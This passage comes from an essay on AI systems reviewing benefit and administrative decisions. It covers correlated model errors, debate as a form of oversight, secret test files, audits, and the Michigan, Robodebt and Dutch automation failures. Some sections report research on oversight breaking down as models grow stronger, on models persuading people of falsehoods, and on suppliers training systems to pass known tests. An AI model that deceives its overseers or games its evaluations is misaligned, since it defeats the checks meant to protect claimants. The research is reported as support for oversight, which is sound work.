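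The participants' objections to the algorithm were mostly practical. Chen and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how much of the fairness gap came from different beliefs about the two judges. They attributed about 29% of the gap to the belief that the algorithm was less accurate and 27% to the belief that it was less thorough. Only 12% came from doubts about whether it understood John's perspective, and 2% from doubts about whether he felt he had been able to put his case. If this is right, good evidence that an AI reviewer is accurate would make people think it fairer. But the method depends on strong assumptions, including that no other difference between participants affected both their beliefs and their ratings.

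An AI reviewer built on a language model could offer the hearing fairly easily, and would probably ask better questions than the computer in the story. But it could not honestly offer the flowchart, because its written reasons might not show how much each factor affected its decision.

The participants were also reading about somebody else's case, and people who have lost their own benefits may feel differently. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so public opinion may have changed since. Neither study varied whether John could appeal to a human, an option that most current laws require. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) gives some idea of what people expect from such a right. It analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found that people wanted much the same process for challenging an algorithm's decision as for challenging a human's.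 But most of the submissions came from academics and businesses, and few came from the people most likely to need an appeal.

### When the judge sees the AI's answer

These experiments suggest that how a court organises human review may matter as much as whether it allows such review. Green is pessimistic about most forms of oversight, but sees promise in having people make a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion. People work better with the algorithm when they do this.

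A tribunal judge hearing MM's appeal from an AI reviewer could read the file, listen to him and his partner, and record a provisional score before opening the AI's ruling. If the ruling differed from her score, she would have to decide whether she or the AI had missed something. The court could also keep the provisional scores and measure how often judges changed their minds after reading the AI's ruling, and in which direction.

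This is harder in an appeal on a point of law, because the judge has to read the ruling to know whether it contains a legal error. She could still read the regulation and the facts first and write down what she thought "social support" meant. Either way, the appeal would take nearly as long as it would without the AI, so the court would save time only on cases that nobody appealed.

Courts with long queues will be tempted to skip the first step and have judges start from the AI's ruling. Those judges would have a lot to do and a ruling that takes effort to verify, which are conditions that encourage automation bias. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, people may also pay too little attention when a task demands too little of them. If an AI reviewer were right in 98 of every 100 appeals, a judge might go for weeks without finding a mistake and gradually stop looking.

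A court could counter this by mixing in a few fictitious appeals in which the AI's ruling contains a known error. Airports do something similar when they show X-ray screeners images of weapons that are not there. The court would also learn how many errors its judges catch, which it could not learn from real judicial review cases. The judges should probably hold those results, since a minister could use them to discredit a judge who had ruled against the government.

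New evidence is the judge's best reason to disagree with the AI. A benefit claimant can supply it at a hearing, but judicial review relies mostly on documents the AI reviewer would already have read. Without new evidence, a judge can improve on the AI's ruling only by reasoning better or by spotting something the AI overlooked.

Most of the bail judges used their extra information badly, so a court might require a judge who reverses the AI on the facts to name the evidence that changed the result. She should also have to explain a decision to uphold the AI, because otherwise the rule would make agreeing with it the easier choice.

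## Whether one AI system can check another

A judge who checks an AI reviewer's rulings may stop looking for mistakes after weeks without finding one. A second AI system would not tire, and it could check every ruling, not only those that people appealed. But according to the dilemma, the second system could check the first only if it were better, and then the government would already be using it instead.

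### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose an AI reviewer makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and each case has two possible outcomes. A second system, also right 95% of the time, decides the same cases without seeing the first system's answers. If the two systems' errors are independent, the second will get about 95% of those 50 cases right, so its answer will differ from the first system's in about 47 of them.

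The second system will also make about 47 errors in cases that the first got right. In each of these roughly 95 disagreements, one of the systems must be wrong, and somebody has to decide which. The judge from the earlier examples, who is right 80% of the time, would correct about 38 errors and introduce nine or ten. The check would leave about 22 errors, fewer than half as many as the first system makes alone, even though the second system is no better than the first and the judge is worse than both.

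The check works much less well if the systems tend to go wrong in the same cases. If the second system repeats 60% of the first system's errors, it catches only 20 of the 50. A less accurate system with different errors would then be more useful:

| Second system | Errors it catches | Right decisions it disputes | Errors left after the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, independent errors | 47 | 47 | 22 |
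| 95% accurate, repeats 60% of the errors | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 45 | 95 | 33 |

It is therefore more important for a checker to make different errors from the system it checks than to be more accurate. Accuracy still affects how much the judge has to read, which would be 140 files with the 90% system and only 40 with the one that repeats the first system's errors.

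A third system could take the judge's place. If three systems were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in only about seven cases in 1,000. All of this depends on the errors being independent, and in real models they are not.

### How often real models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared mistakes, compared with 13% expected by chance.

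Kim and colleagues calculated this 60% only from questions that both models missed, whereas the example needs the share of one system's errors that the other also makes. Their figure matters when a case has more than two possible outcomes, as with a PIP score. If two systems gave MM different wrong scores, the disagreement would at least alert the court to a problem. The court would get no such warning if both gave him the same wrong score.

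Models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both missed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right. The measure therefore takes the agreement above what independent models of the same accuracy would reach and divides it by the largest excess possible. In the example, two independent systems would agree in 90.5% of cases. The systems that share 60% of their errors agree in 96%, so their score is (0.96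 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. Independent systems would score 0 and identical ones 1. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this increase.

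Overlapping mistakes also distort the marks that models give each other. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and tended to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. This link was weaker but still present after the researchers adjusted for each model's actual accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking others overrated those less accurate than itself and underrated those more accurate, because it marked right answers as wrong whenever it had got the question wrong itself. The dilemma is therefore partly right, since a system that marks another against its own answers can't recognise one that is better than it. A court can avoid this problem by treating a disagreement as a reason to look at the case, rather than counting it as an error by the first system.

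These studies used models from early 2025 or before. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) later tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were right 91% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

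Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on these items was 5.8 votes, so people share errors too, but less. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. Some of the models' shared errors may have been defensible readings that most people rejected, though these could still harm a claimant whose case depended on the reading most people chose.

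Using more varied models helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, instruction style or training run did not eliminate their shared errors.

Models may also fail together because none of them knows the relevant law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models. The best answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness when it had to write its own answer. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. But the models had to answer from memory. A court would give its systems the statute, which should remove many of the errors they share because they don't know the law, but they would probably still share errors from misreading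 it.

None of these studies measured how many of one system's wrong rulings another would repeat in the same kind of case, which is what a court would most need to know. A court could measure this by running both systems on files with known errors before buying either.

### A court system with one supplier

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. Suppose official guidance defined "social support" too narrowly, and advice websites, law firms and news reports all repeated the mistake. Models from rival companies could then all learn it from hundreds of pages that seemed to confirm one another. Developers also train some models on other models' answers, which can pass mistakes on directly.

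The effect grows when several stages of review use AI. Suppose the department's software wrongly refuses 50 people, who all appeal to an AI tribunal and then to an AI appeal court. If the systems are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the tribunal will repeat two or three of the refusals, and the appeal court will probably repeat none. If one supplier's model makes all three decisions from the same file, all 50 may lose every time. Even if each stage repeats only 60% of the errors that reach it, 18 people will lose at every stage, and the three decisions against each of them will appear to confirm each other.

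Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Employers used language models to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers ranking people independently at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. The problem was worst when all the employers used the same model. Using different models from one company was much better, and only slightly worse than using models from several companies.

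This suggests that a court should at least use a different model from the department's, and that a different supplier would help a little more. The court could also give the systems different tasks, so that one decides the claim from the regulations while another looks only for evidence that the ruling left out. For simple steps such as adding up points, an ordinary program with fixed rules would make fewer errors than a language model, and different ones.

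### Debate before a weaker judge

In another approach, called debate, two AI systems defend different answers over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. For example, one system might argue that MM should score two points for engaging with other people, and the other that he should score four.

Debate relies on the fact that finding a flaw can be easier than finding the answer. If a ruling depends on 20 findings, the opponent needs to refute only one, and can direct the judge to the weakest. If one finding is that MM never said he needed trained help, the opponent can quote the passage where he did. The judge then only has to read that passage, not redo the whole case.

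*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the theory behind this. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that if both sides play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can reach right answers to problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The judge could never work through these problems alone, but she can follow the dispute from step to step until she reaches one small enough to check.

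Legal disputes cannot always be reduced to such a step. Two systems could agree on every fact about MM and still disagree about the meaning of "social support", and no passage in the file would settle the disagreement. Debate is therefore better at exposing mistakes about evidence than at resolving disputes about interpretation.

In an early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave two models opposite answers to defend. They repeated each debate with the positions swapped, so that a judge who favoured whichever answer came first would not distort the result. Judges reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive, which was encouraging because developers can readily make models more persuasive.

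Later work has qualified the result. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, possibly a wrong one it was assigned, and with a judge who gets no help. The paper notes that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after the debaters have trained against the judge long enough to settle on their best strategies. Its experiments, like those of Khan and colleagues, used debaters without that training, so they test the theory only indirectly. According to *The Oversight Game*, research on weak models judging strong ones has found that oversight works in some conditions but fails when the gap in ability becomes too large.

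*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to estimate where this happens. It rates systems on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in 11. When the system being checked was rated 400 points above its overseer, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 52% for debate. It was about 14% for Mafia, a game in which players lie about who they are, and 10% for finding a back door hidden in computer code. Stronger systems were harder to oversee even when the gap stayed the same.

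These results came from games, so the percentages would not carry over to benefit claims, but the pattern partly revives the dilemma. A somewhat weaker system can usefully check a stronger one. However, if one AI reviewer became far more capable than every other system and every person, debate might no longer expose its mistakes.

Debate also assumes that a false position is harder to defend than a true one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this by having language models try to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. The models were less persuasive when arguing for falsehoods only if people were already confident of the truth. Judges are often unsure in the cases where they most need help, so this result is a reason against letting a single system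 advise them. It is a weaker reason against debate, because a second system attacks the false claim.

A good opponent would particularly help claimants without a lawyer, because it could write their reply to the ruling before the judge reads either side. It should not be a copy of the first system, though. A copy told to attack the ruling may find flaws it would otherwise miss, but if neither system recognises the importance of what MM's partner said, neither will mention it.

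### Testing the system as a whole

A court could also test an AI reviewer while it is in use by giving it files with planted legal errors, like those suggested earlier for comparing AI systems with judges. The court would have to keep these files secret, since a supplier that obtained them could train its model to pass. It should also mix them with real cases, so that nobody could run a more careful version of the system just for the test.

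Larger tests can detect rarer errors. A system that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 test cases. A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore good evidence of an error rate below 1%, but only for cases like those in the test. A fault affecting one claim in 1,000 would appear in a random sample of 300 only about a quarter of the time, yet a system that decided a million claims would make that mistake about 1,000 times. To find such faults reliably, testers would have to include rare kinds of claim deliberately.

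Consistency checks can also reveal bias. A tester copies a file, changes one legally irrelevant fact, such as the claimant's name, and checks whether the result changes. Suppose the tester compares British-sounding names with foreign ones in 1,000 pairs of files, and 40 pairs produce different results. If randomness in the model were the only cause, about 20 of those differences should favour each type of name. If 30 favour British-sounding names and ten favour foreign ones, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. The 40 differences are a problem whether or not they show bias, because the results differed for no legally relevant reason.

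Deciding which facts are irrelevant can be a legal question. A claimant's savings are irrelevant to PIP. Her job isn't part of the scoring rules either, but working in a busy shop may be evidence of how well she copes with strangers. A second AI system could write thousands of paired files without being better than the first, but a person who knew the law would have to approve the kinds of change it made.

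### Courts that review audits

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by Nicholas Caputo, proposes making this kind of testing a legal requirement. An American agency would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on any AI system it relied on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would record what the system decides and whether staff ever depart from it. It would also include error rates for different groups, attempts to make the system fail, and every later change to the system. If the supplier claimed that some information was a trade secret, the agency would have to explain what was missing and why.

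The court would defer to an agency that met the audit standards and obtained independent verification, and would review the decisions of other agencies more sceptically.

If an update to the system substantially changed who succeeds or which factors affect the result, the agency would have to give public notice and explain the change. Caputo reasons that such an update would in effect amend the rule that the system applies. Auditors would have to compare the versions case by case, because the change might not affect the totals. For example, both versions might allow 400 of 1,000 test claims, but 50 of the successful claimants might be different people.

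Caputo wants several kinds of auditor, because an agency's own staff may miss the same problems as the team that built the system. Outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, would check the staff's work, and a central office would focus on the systems with the most serious effects. AI auditors might eventually examine every decision instead of a sample. The research on correlated errors is a reason to choose AI auditors from different suppliers and to measure how many planted errors they miss.

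He thinks such oversight is feasible because checking work generally takes fewer resources than producing it, and because auditors can reuse a test across many cases. He accepts that his proposal will fail if the resources needed for audits grow as fast as the complexity of the systems.

The proposal assumes that human courts will review the agencies' audits. If an AI took over those courts' work, a human court would still have to review the audits, or nobody independent could say whether they were good enough. Its judges might be slower and less accurate than the AI at deciding benefit claims but still be able to see that the auditors had never tested a claim like MM's.

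Administrative law already relies on overseers who know less than the bodies they oversee. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that agencies usually know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them, and that they may drift from their intended purpose. Legislatures respond by giving agencies limited tasks and a principle to follow. Courts check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even when they cannot tell whether its conclusion was correct. Members of the public can comment on proposed rules and often know things that the experts do not.

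Caputo suggests similar conditions for delegating decisions about AI policy to AI systems, and would reserve some decisions for people. For example, an AI might propose when a developer should test a model for serious risks, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it does not cover AI courts. Still, more than a century of experience with expert agencies is strong evidence that a decision-maker does not have to be better than another to check it.

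The comparison between an official and an AI system is weakest when it comes to the reasons they give. A court can require an official to explain herself under oath, and she may lose her job if she lies. Neither the oath nor the threat of dismissal would make a language model's stated reasons more reliable. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal workings well enough to see what it relied on, which nobody can do with an official's mind. He accepts that current methods give only limited insight into large models. Until they improve, tests of what the system does are more reliable than the reasons it gives.

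### Who controls the tests

Whoever writes the tests decides what counts as an error. Suppose the answer key for an AI reviewer treats encouragement from a trained helper as mere prompting. A system that followed the Supreme Court's view in MM's case would fail the test, and its supplier would retrain it. Claimants like MM would then lose, even though nobody had overturned any ruling.

The body that chooses the tests and can retrain or withdraw the system therefore holds the final authority that the dilemma asks about, even if the law forbids it to change any individual decision. Its members need not be better than the AI at deciding cases, but they must be independent of the parties, because a minister who controlled the tests could respond to a series of defeats by changing which answers count as correct.

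*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would let courts and the legislature delegate to the executive their power to define what an audit must cover. That may be reasonable for an agency's own software, but with an AI reviewer, the government would be setting the audit standard for the system that judges its decisions.

A safer arrangement would divide the work. A panel of judges could write the test cases and publish them once they were no longer in use, so that lawyers could dispute the answers. A separate public body could run the tests and order retraining or suspension if the system missed more errors than a preset limit allowed. Parliament would keep the power to change the law or end the scheme. The supplier should not be able to update the system on its own, because it would then have much of this authority without having been given it.

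These bodies would also have to deal with past cases when they found a fault. Caputo notes that cancelling every decision an AI system had made could leave huge numbers of people waiting, many of them unaffected by the fault. A corrected system could at least rerun the old files quickly and pick out the results that changed, whereas DWP's checks after MM's case took four years.

Suspending the system would be harder because new claims would keep arriving. The public body could suspend it only if enough trained judges were available to hear those claims, so a government that adopted an AI reviewer would have to keep employing people who could do its work.

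## What happened when administrative decisions were automated

For nearly two years, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. Most of the accusations were wrong, although anyone accused could appeal. The agency gave the decisions back to trained staff in August 2015. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials demanded money that people did not owe, or far more than was fair, even though those people could also go to human tribunals and courts.

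Most of the software in these cases applied fixed rules, so the cases are weak evidence of how well a language model would decide a claim. They are better evidence about human review, because they show which mistakes reached a reviewer and what governments did when a reviewer found one.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and whether claimants had committed fraud. Its designers meant it to work without human oversight, Bridge Michigan reports. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

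Much of the trouble arose because the agency often took a person's wages for a whole quarter and spread them evenly across the weeks, although her benefit depended on what she earned in each week. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefit for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $600 a week, so she appears to have hidden $600 in every week that she claimed. This averaging was behind 72% of the reversals in one later review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the practice.

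Only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Engstrom and Ho (2020) observe in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that lawsuits over simple rule-based systems like this one have mostly concerned inadequate notice and heavy fines after very short deadlines, and rarely software that nobody could understand.

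When the state re-examined some of the findings, it concluded that 93% were wrong. The agency then began reviewing another 28,000 cases, and by May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%. The software seems to have made the first group of findings alone, while staff had played some part in the second. If so, the agency reversed nearly half of the findings it checked even where staff had been involved. Some of those reversals reflect missing evidence, though, because the agency reversed any finding based on averaged figures unless the employer supplied weekly ones, and employers were often slow to cooperate.

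In the earlier calculation, appeals worked well because people with good cases were more likely to appeal. This hardly mattered in Michigan, where about 92% of the appealed findings failed, and so did 93% of those in the first re-examination, most of which presumably nobody had appealed. The appeals therefore gave the agency good evidence that the whole system was faulty, but each successful appeal cancelled only one person's finding.

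Journalists, the auditor, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a wider correction, with Levin calling for a review of every automated fraud finding. The agency finished its review in August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency was judging its own work, which is normally a weakness, but the review reached people who had never appealed. The computer system was still in place in December 2023, when the agency's director wrote a letter blaming it for the 93% error rate and describing plans for a $78 million replacement (Dale, 2023).

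### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake over longer periods. Its Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records, converted it into a fortnightly average, and automatically sent a debt notice to anyone whose benefit seemed too high for that income. A student who worked for the first half of the year and claimed benefit for the second would appear to have earned half her wage throughout. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not follow the rules for calculating income.

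Australia's robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several took their own lives while officials pursued them for false debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Before the scheme began, officials had legal advice from 2014 that averaging would not be lawful. Early in 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, told the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, that new legislation might be needed. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the proposal to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging.

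A person who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could hear the case in two stages. A new tribunal replaced it in October 2024 and kept both stages. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* explains that usually only the claimant takes part in the first stage, which is supposed to be quick and informal. This spares her from arguing against a government lawyer, but it also means nobody from the department has to defend its method.

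On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. The Royal Commission counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, a figure a minister cites in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That is roughly one decision for every 900 people who paid.

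The government never appealed Carney's decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging. An appeal to the second stage would have made the cases public, and a defeat there would have been much harder to ignore. The department instead accepted its losses in individual cases, giving up a few hundred debts while the scheme continued.

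The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. A language model could now read all 13,000 and pick out the ones that rejected the same practice, which would help a department that wanted to know. But better reading would not have fixed the dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, which the commissioner also found, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

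APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme had met heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. That month the government also conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts that other checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the court found it unlawful.

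The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, among other remedies, a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to the attention of the department's most senior official, and publication of first-stage decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. In March 2026, a member of parliament was still calling for a law on automated decisions (Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

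### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Australian tribunal was right, but the government ignored it. Dutch courts had the power to change what the government did, but for eight years the highest of them upheld a rule that it now says it should have abandoned sooner.

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and 656,000 received it in 2019. The tax authority generally paid first and checked later. It used automation to handle the enormous number of decisions and a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which claims to check. But the central dispute in court was about a legal rule that made parents repay the whole allowance if they could not prove they had paid all of a year's childcare costs. In one case, €190 was unexplained and the authority demanded thousands of euros back.

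The statute did not specify what should happen to parents who could prove only some of their costs. The highest administrative court, a division of the Raad van State (Council of State), accepted the tax authority's strict reading in 2011 and 2012. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare allowance cases"), the court's 2021 review of its own conduct, explains why that reading had seemed reasonable. Many of the first parents to appeal had proved almost none of their costs, and one family could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 it had received. The legislature had deliberately left out a hardship exception, and politicians were demanding tougher action against fraud. The rule stayed the same in later years even as the parents' mistakes became smaller.

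Parents could object to the tax authority, appeal to a district court, and then appeal to the Raad van State. Between 2008 and 2020 that court received 1,875 appeals about the allowance and ruled on 1,591. Parents won on several other points, but none overturned the all-or-nothing rule before October 2019. Parents withdrew 21.2% of appeals before the hearing, a figure that shocked Schuurmans (2021), a law professor.

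Some lower judges saw the problem. According to *Mens of computer* ("Human or computer"; Bolhuis, 2021), most administrative judges saw little room to soften the rule, even when they thought the result was disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, softened it anyway. The Rotterdam court also set out its arguments in a letter, which judges from both levels discussed in February 2014. The Raad van State discussed the letter and the Rotterdam rulings internally, but changed nothing and never replied.

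More than sixty judges took part in the Raad van State's childcare cases, and they debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. But some judges and staff later said that the emphasis on treating every case alike had made it hard to raise their unease about a particular result. Precedent is meant to make judges treat similar cases alike, but it also makes them tend to commit the same errors, as would happen if every courtroom used the same AI model.

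The judges also relied on bad information. When they asked what repayment would mean for a family, the tax authority's representatives regularly answered that parents could pay what they could afford for 24 months, after which the authority would not pursue the rest. The judges concluded that the consequences were manageable. But the authority ignored certain debts when calculating what parents could afford, and some families with payment plans still faced forced collection. The administrative judges saw little of this because disputes about collection went to the civil courts.

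Anderson (2022) recounts that benefits staff inside the authority had concluded by 2013 that reclaiming a whole year's allowance over the smallest shortfall was disproportionate, but their plan to change the practice failed. In March 2017, after a court ruling, the service's own legal coordinator wrote a very critical memo, but the authority did not act on it.

From 2016 the Raad van State softened the rule slightly. It stopped the authority from reclaiming money more than five years later or because of rounding differences. It also encouraged settlements, which ended about a hundred cases. The settlements helped the families concerned, but the court now thinks they delayed a general solution by removing some of the worst cases from its docket. It kept no register of the settlements and did not tell the lower courts about them.

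On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the rule. One of its two rulings that day concerned parents who had received €15,937 in each of two years and could not account for €2,174 in the first year and €8,016 in the second. Under the old rule they would have owed all €31,874. The court now required the tax authority to keep the consequences proportionate, both when it decided parents' entitlement and when it reclaimed money. The judges had reinterpreted the unchanged statute, and they expressly left an opening for families who had lost under the old interpretation.

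The change spread quickly. The government altered its policy, the legislature added hardship provisions, and in 2020 the court dealt with only nine childcare allowance cases. But the Dutch cabinet credits a few persistent journalists, lawyers, members of parliament and people inside the government with exposing the affair.

Hasday's test of agreement with a higher court would not have revealed the mistake. Before October 2019, the Rotterdam judges would have scored badly on it, while a judge or an AI that always applied the strict rule would have scored well. Outside experts would not have helped much either. The Raad van State notes that legal scholars had raised no criticism before the change, although most who have written about it since think the old reading was wrong. A language model could no doubt have made the argument for proportionality, but the court had already received that argument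 in a letter from other judges.

Nobody above the court could make it account for the delay. After a parliamentary committee criticised it, the court's president replied in a law journal that it was highly unusual for such a committee to judge the highest administrative court on points of law (Van Ettekoven (2021)). A member of parliament proposed an investigation independent of the Raad van State (Van Brenk (2021), in *Motie van het lid Van Brenk*). The court's own review had outside advisers, including Schuurmans, and its staff spoke to parents and their lawyers. The review concluded that the court could and should have changed course earlier, and the court apologised. The review was more critical than one might expect from a court investigating itself, but it began only after the scandal was public.

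### Software that checks draft disability decisions

The closest working example of AI reviewing this kind of decision is at the US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits. Its administrative law judges hear claimants' appeals, and its Appeals Council can review the judges' decisions. Engstrom and Ho report that in one region in 2018, one judge granted 8% of claims and another granted 98%, a gap far too large to be explained by chance.

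The agency's Insight software checks draft decisions for mistakes. Kurt Glaze, a lawyer who became an analyst at the agency, developed it from existing policies and decision trees, which map about 2,000 routes through a disability case. The software combines the text of the draft with information that staff enter in a set form. It finds relevant passages by searching for fixed patterns of words, analysing how the words relate to each other, and using classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories.

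Suppose a draft decision accepts that a claimant cannot lift more than ten pounds, but denies her the benefit because she could work as a warehouse packer. The Insight software can extract the lifting limit and the job from the draft and compare them with the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes what each job involves. If the job requires heavier lifting, Insight flags a possible inconsistency, and the judge or a staff lawyer decides whether to correct the draft.

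The software only has to detect that two parts of the draft conflict, and it cannot establish how much the claimant can lift. It would also do little to narrow the gap between the two judges at 8% and 98%, because a consistent draft can grant or refuse the same claim, depending on whose evidence the judge believes.

The Appeals Council began using Insight in 2016 and hearing offices began in 2017, with use voluntary in both. Early results suggested that staff who used it worked faster and had fewer drafts returned for errors. But people who volunteer to use new software may be more careful or enthusiastic than their colleagues, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. In 2020, Engstrom and Ho considered its effect on judges' decisions still unclear. The agency's public inventory of AI uses listed Insight in 2023, but there is little public evidence of how widely judges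 rely on it now or how often its warnings are right.

The Appeals Council tried two other tools. One grouped similar cases so that staff could handle them together. The reported results of a pilot were 7% higher productivity and 12.5% fewer errors, though managers had again chosen whether to take part. The other tool predicted which claims would succeed in full, so that staff could consider granting them without a hearing. A mistaken prediction would mostly cost the government money or waste some staff time, because a claim the model did not pick would go to a hearing as usual.

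Unlike an AI reviewer, Insight cannot overturn decisions, and it belongs to the agency whose decisions it checks. It compares drafts with the agency's own policies, so a draft that faithfully followed an unlawful policy would pass. Similar software at the Dutch tax authority might well have flagged an official for letting a family keep part of its allowance.

### Instalments in England and a robot judge in Estonia

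England's courts use an algorithm to make one small decision in Online Civil Money Claims, a service for people who are owed money. Suppose a man admits that he owes £1,200 and offers £50 a month, but the person he owes wants the money sooner. The algorithm sets the instalments based on the income and spending he has declared. Either of them can then ask a judge to reconsider.

In ordinary county court claims, a court officer can set the instalments, and the parties have a similar right to go to a judge. The software has taken over the court officer's calculation without changing the judge's role. It doesn't decide whether the debtor owes the money, because he has admitted it. A judge who changes the result may know something that the form left out, such as a new baby or an irregular wage. The courts do not seem to publish how often people ask for reconsideration or how often they succeed,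 so there is no way to tell how well the arrangement works.

Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it had never had a project to develop a "robot judge", or even an ambition to start one. It was correcting a 2019 story in the magazine Wired, which people still cite as proof that AI courts exist. Wired had reported that the ministry wanted an AI to decide disputes of less than €7,000 using documents the parties uploaded, and that the loser could appeal to a human. The ministry said it was interested in automating procedural steps to reduce the courts' workload. Estonia therefore provides no evidence about how an AI judge would perform.

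### How far each correction spread

A successful challenge had very different effects in these systems:

| System | Who heard challenges | What a successful challenge changed | How the general fault ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Appeal judges | One fraud finding | The agency stopped automated findings and re-examined old ones |
| Robodebt | A tribunal, in two stages | One debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded a Federal Court case |
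| Dutch childcare allowance | District courts, then the Raad van State | Usually one family's case, until the 2019 rulings changed the rule | The Raad van State reinterpreted the statute |
| Online Civil Money Claims | A judge | One repayment plan | No general fault is known |

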